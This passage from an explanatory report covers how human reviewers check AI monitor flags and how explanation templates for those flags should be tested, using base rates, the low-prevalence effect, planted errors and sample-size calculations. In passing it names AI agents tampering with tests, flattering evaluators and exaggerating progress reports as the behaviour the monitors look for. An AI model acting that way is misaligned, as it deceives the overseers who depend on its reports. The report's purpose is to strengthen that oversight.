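People were better at judging whether a language model's answer was right when the answer's wording matched the model's internal confidence. This is moderate evidence for having monitors show a confidence score, provided the score means what readers think it means.

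The score in *RH-Detect* is the probability that the user would want the case flagged, which is easy to mistake for the probability that the agent cheated. A cautious user might want to see every case with a 10% chance of cheating, so a score of 95 could be reasonable for a case that is probably harmless.

A monitor's scores can also badly mislead reviewers if harmful actions are much rarer in real use than in the test set used to adjust the scores. Suppose that half the cases in the test set are harmful, and that nine in ten cases with a score of 90% are harmful. The evidence behind that score is then nine times as likely to appear in a harmful case as in a harmless one. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful in real use, the same evidence implies a probability of harm of about 0.9%, but the reviewer would still see "90%".

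A track record avoids some of these problems because it comes from the queue the reviewer is working on. But 12 real flags out of 150 is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. The record also depends on earlier reviewers' judgments. If they wrongly dismissed real flags, the record would count those flags as false alarms, and the low rate would encourage the next reviewer to dismiss even more.

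Severity needs its own field, separate from probability, because a 5% chance of a serious theft may deserve attention before a 60% chance of an exaggerated progress report. The two numbers may be more useful for deciding which cases to review first than for judging any one case. The comparison of tiered drug alerts tentatively supports sorting cases this way, but the radiologists' ranked lists suggest that people may trust whatever comes first.

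### Where the verdict stands

In the photo template, the reviewer makes a decision before seeing the monitor's verdict. The evidence for this order is weak, and answering first can backfire if the review ends whenever the person and the AI agree. A monitor's report should therefore show the verdict and let the reviewer decide again, even when the first decision matches the verdict.

The order can hide only part of the verdict, because the monitor flagged every case in the queue. A team could mix in unflagged cases so that reviewers could not assume each case was suspicious. Adding one for every flagged case would double the workload. It would also lower the share of harmful cases in the queue from about 8% to about 4%, which might make reviewers even less careful.

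Asking a specific question has somewhat better support, since having to name the faulty step may be part of why students did well with diagrams. Asking the reviewer which line decided the matter also takes only a few seconds. The reviewer should answer before reading the monitor's full rationale, so that the answer doesn't just repeat it, as specialists' justifications often did when they worked with a coding agent.

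### Reports for people and records for machines

A format can be useful to software even if it doesn't help human readers. Joshi's system uses the same analysis to produce an illustrated report for people and a separate file for other software. Monitors could do the same. The software needs a fixed category, a numerical score and exact line numbers, while the reviewer needs the text of those lines and the competing explanations.

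Machine-readable fields can help reviewers indirectly by letting software group similar flags. Suppose 60 of the 100 mistaken flags came from the same harmless backup script. If the reviewer could examine those 60 as one item, the 109 flags would shrink to 50 items, and about 18% of them would be real. That could save more time than any change to the wording of a report. But a harmful action that resembles the backup script could go unnoticed in the group, so someone should still check a sample of each group.

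Fixed categories also let a team count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are not yet a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is on average. The estimate has to allow for mistaken flags:

share harmful = (share flagged − share of harmless cases flagged) ÷ (share of harmful cases caught − share of harmless cases flagged)

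In the first example, the monitor flagged 1.09% of actions. With a catch rate of 90% and a rate of mistaken flags of 1%, the formula correctly estimates that about 0.1% of actions are harmful. But if the team believed that the rate of mistaken flags was 0.9%, it would estimate 0.21%, about twice the true figure. When 2% of actions are harmful, the same error changes the estimate only from 2.0% to 2.1%. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds better for common misbehaviour than for rare, serious misbehaviour.

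Counts are also hard to interpret when their categories are broad. *RH-Detect* uses one score for behaviour that ranges from tampering with tests to flattering an evaluator. If the average score rises, readers can't tell from the score alone which behaviour has become more common. Narrower categories would fix that, but unusual cases might not fit any of them, so the list needs an "other" category whose cases someone reads.

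## How to test an explanation template on reviewers

Most of the evidence for the template in the photo case comes from other tasks, so a team that wants to use it should test it first. The team will do much of that work before any reviewer sees an item.

### Change only the form

The team writes one explanation for each item and presents it both as a paragraph and in the template, using the same sentences, verdict, facts and links to the record. If the template has a field for what the monitor did not examine, the paragraph needs a sentence with that information.

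*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a strict comparison of this kind. Its 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, using heatmaps meant to mark the part of each curve behind the AI's decision. The heatmaps looked alike in every group, but the marked area covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the right part. Average accuracy was 69%, 62%, 54% and 53% respectively. Only the position of the marks differed between groups, so it would explain any reliable gap in accuracy.

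A template that asks for a first decision also changes the reviewer's task, and that change needs its own test.

Two more groups make the results easier to interpret. One sees the verdict without reasons, and the other answers the same question from only the raw record. If people with only the record catch as many errors as people with the template, the machine's report isn't helping them, even if people catch more errors with the template than with the paragraph. The test should assign reviewers to groups at random and show every item in every format, so that no group gets easier errors.

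### Plant errors, including omissions

The team can plant errors itself so that it knows which outputs are wrong. In the restaurant example, it could put an expensive restaurant in a cheap price tier, add a step that contradicts an earlier one, or drop the step on cuisine for a restaurant that isn't French. Each change should make the recommendation wrong. A correct recommendation with a faulty reason belongs in a separate category, because a reviewer who rejects it has raised a false alarm but may have read the explanation carefully.

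Planted errors are often too easy to catch. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers, and had to start again because the models found the first set too easily. Making the errors harder required deleting text as well as altering it. In the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and all the systems together caught 93, missing seven omissions. A small pilot with human reviewers can identify errors that nearly everyone or nobody catches, which can then be removed because they can't show a difference between formats.

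Omissions take the most care to plant. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the rest failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A second person should therefore search each item for the information that is supposed to be missing.

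Fox and colleagues also kept a correct version of each flawed note, with the fact intact. These correct versions are good for measuring false alarms because they match the flawed ones in subject, length and difficulty. No reviewer should see both versions of the same note.

Language models are a poor substitute for human reviewers in this test. When Fox and colleagues asked models to score flawed notes and matching notes without the flaw, the models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of pairs with an omission. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Park and colleagues' online workers missed omissions more often than other errors, so the difficulty of catching omissions may depend on the readers and the task.

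Planted errors may also differ from the ones an AI makes by itself. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how well the benchmark's errors match those in real papers. A team with confirmed mistakes from its own system should include some of them in the test.

### Record what reviewers do

The main measure should be the decision that takes effect at work, which is whether the reviewer accepts, rejects or escalates the output. Reviewers can notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%).

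The question should use the real form's wording and stay the same in every group, since asking directly about errors may prompt reviewers to look for them. A question about which part is wrong can come after the decision.

Reviewers should also state the probability that each of their decisions is right. Paying them according to the accuracy of these probabilities encourages honest answers. One common rule deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. A reviewer who is wrong loses 0.81 points after stating 90%, but 0.36 after stating 60%.

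Software can record how long each decision takes and whether the reviewer opens the evidence. Opinions about the template are worth collecting but can't replace these measures. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of the explanations were related to their own accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

### Why rare errors need a second test

The first test should contain about equal numbers of wrong and correct items, so that it measures the detection and false-alarm rates with similar precision. But people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

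The effect also seems to occur in skilled work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
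| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The clinic and the laboratory differed significantly in misses but not in false alarms. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, so those cancers were visible. The settings differed in more than the share of cancers, though Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they thought the patients were real.

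The low-prevalence effect comes mostly from a shift in response bias (c). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, c was 1.8 standard deviations higher, meaning people leaned much further towards answering "no target". Sensitivity (d′) did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in c, so the true shift may be smaller than 1.8.

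If the same holds for AI errors, a balanced test can show which template gives the higher d′, but not how many errors reviewers will miss at work. If a template gives a d′ of 1.5, reviewers with a neutral cut-off (c = 0) would catch 77% of errors and reject 23% of correct outputs. If c rose to 0.8 when errors were rare, they would catch only 48% of errors and reject 6% of correct outputs, although they could tell right from wrong just as well.

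Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. A majority vote does worse than the individual voters when most of them are likely to be wrong.

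### Running the realistic test

The second test should use the error rate that reviewers face at work. Most of an AI monitor's flags are mistaken, so the team would plant a few cases of genuine misbehaviour among many mistaken flags. The team can add these cases to the normal queue, as Evans and colleagues did, provided that reviewers have consented and software stops any planted case before it has real consequences.

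Planting too many cases changes the behaviour the team wants to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare letter T among Ls. Adding 50 displays that contained a T to a block of 250 ordinary ones made the students better at finding the rare targets in the ordinary displays. When students searched for two letters, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added displays. Planting many price errors in a queue could therefore make reviewers better at finding them, and the system would look safer than it is. Evans and colleagues avoided this by adding cases slowly, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%.

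Reviewers in the test should get the same feedback as they do at work, which is often none, because feedback also affects their decisions. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in c in studies that told people after every display whether they had been right. They also describe classification experiments without feedback in which people did the opposite, counting more doubtful cases as targets when clear ones became rare.

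Test sessions should be as long as real ones. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If that is right, a 15-minute test would fail to show many of the misses that happen in real sessions.

### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors with the paragraph, and the team would adopt a template that raised this to 70%. The usual formula for the number of judgments of wrong items in each format is

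n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 354

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. The term in square brackets measures the chance variation in the two rates.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but a careful reviewer tends to do well on many items. If each reviewer judges m wrong items and answers from the same reviewer have a correlation of r, the team has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten items and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and each format needs about 672 judgments from 68 reviewers. Doubling the wrong items to 20 per reviewer would only reduce the number of reviewers to 52, because the extra answers come from the same people.

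The correct items may require an even larger sample. If the false-alarm rate is 10% with both formats, a study needs about 846 judgments per format, or 85 reviewers each judging ten correct items, to show that the template raises the rate by less than five points. This assumes a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

A sample of that size is too small to compare formats reliably on each kind of error. If the team divided the wrong items equally among four kinds, it could expect to detect only differences of about 15 points or more within each kind.

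The realistic test takes far more reviewing. If only 8% of flags are real, reviewers have to read 8,400 flags per format to produce 672 judgments of real flags. Most teams could manage only a smaller test, which would reveal a large drop in detection but not a small one.

### Comparing people with an ideal reader

If people perform no better with a template, they may have failed to use it, or there may have been little room for improvement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes these possibilities by calculating how well an ideal reader could do. This reader knows how often each kind of evidence accompanies right and wrong answers, updates the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, and makes the decision with the best expected score. The team chooses the scoring, so it can penalize a missed error more than a false alarm.

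In an invented example, half of an AI's answers are wrong, and a reviewer's score is the percentage of answers they correctly accept or reject. Someone who knows only the error rate will score 50%. A supporting quotation accompanies 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. An ideal reader who sees only whether there is a quotation accepts the answers that have one, rejects the rest, and scores (80% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 75%. With the whole record, the ideal reader scores 95%. If people score 65% without the template and 70% with it, the template has raised their score by five of the 30 percentage points that separated them from the ideal reader.

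Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation software produces from only the full record and the AI's answer adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Such an explanation can help people only by making the information easier to use. They also dispute Fok and Weld's claim that a useful explanation must let people verify the answer. A note that the AI is often unreliable doesn't let people verify anything, but it could lead them to make better use of their own knowledge.

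They applied the method to two earlier studies. People judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake in one study, and whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative in the other.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of important words | +10 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar examples | +8 points |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap of random words | +7 points |
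| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 point |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 points |

Without explanations, people's judgments of the hotel reviews achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain over guessing, so explanations had plenty of room to help. For the books and beers, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions reflected. The researchers could have discovered this by first running a pilot without explanations, as Guo and colleagues recommend.

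The random heatmap highlighted words regardless of their importance, but it produced most of the benefit of the real one. If the AI was more accurate than the participants, any display that made them follow it more often would have raised their scores. A test should therefore include a placebo template with the same fields but uninformative entries, such as "Budget: assessed".

The ideal score is an estimate. Every review is unique, so an ideal reader could score 100% on a set of past cases by memorising them. Guo and colleagues prevent this by grouping similar cases, so the estimate depends partly on how they group them. An earlier method, in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), divides people's losses into those from following the AI too much or too little and those from failing to tell good cases from bad, which is close to the distinction between c and d′.

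### Adopt, reject or test again

The team should decide before the test what size of gain or loss would matter. Baer and colleagues set their limit at ten percentage points. For each comparison, they tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of ten points or more. Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with the 85% heatmaps than with the fully correct ones, but the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7, so they called the result inconclusive. Between the 70% and 55% heatmaps, they found no significant fall and could rule out a fall that large.

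The same approach gives a rule for templates:

| Result of the balanced test, compared with the paragraph | What to do |
|---|---|
| Detection and d′ rise, and false alarms stay within the limit | Run the realistic test, and adopt the template if detection is still better |
| Detection rises only because reviewers reject more of everything | Reject the template and tell reviewers to be stricter |
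| Detection falls by more than the limit | Reject |
| Detection doesn't improve, but reviewers become surer of their wrong decisions | Reject |
| The placebo template does just as well | Reject, since the information in the fields isn't helping |
| Detection rises for altered facts but falls for omissions | Revise the template and test it again |
| The data fit both a useful gain and no gain | Test again with more reviewers |

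The second row needs particular care because d′ is harder to measure than a detection rate. Even with 850 judgments of wrong items and 850 of correct ones in each format, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in d′ only if the difference were about 0.4 or more. The test could miss a smaller difference, so a team shouldn't conclude from a nonsignificant result that d′ is unchanged.

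The rule also lets a team adopt a template that saves time without improving detection, if the test rules out any loss of detection larger than the limit and the realistic test gives the same result.

Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to audit their work. A team that adopts a template could similarly plant a few errors each month to find out whether the benefit lasts once reviewers have read thousands of reports in the same format.
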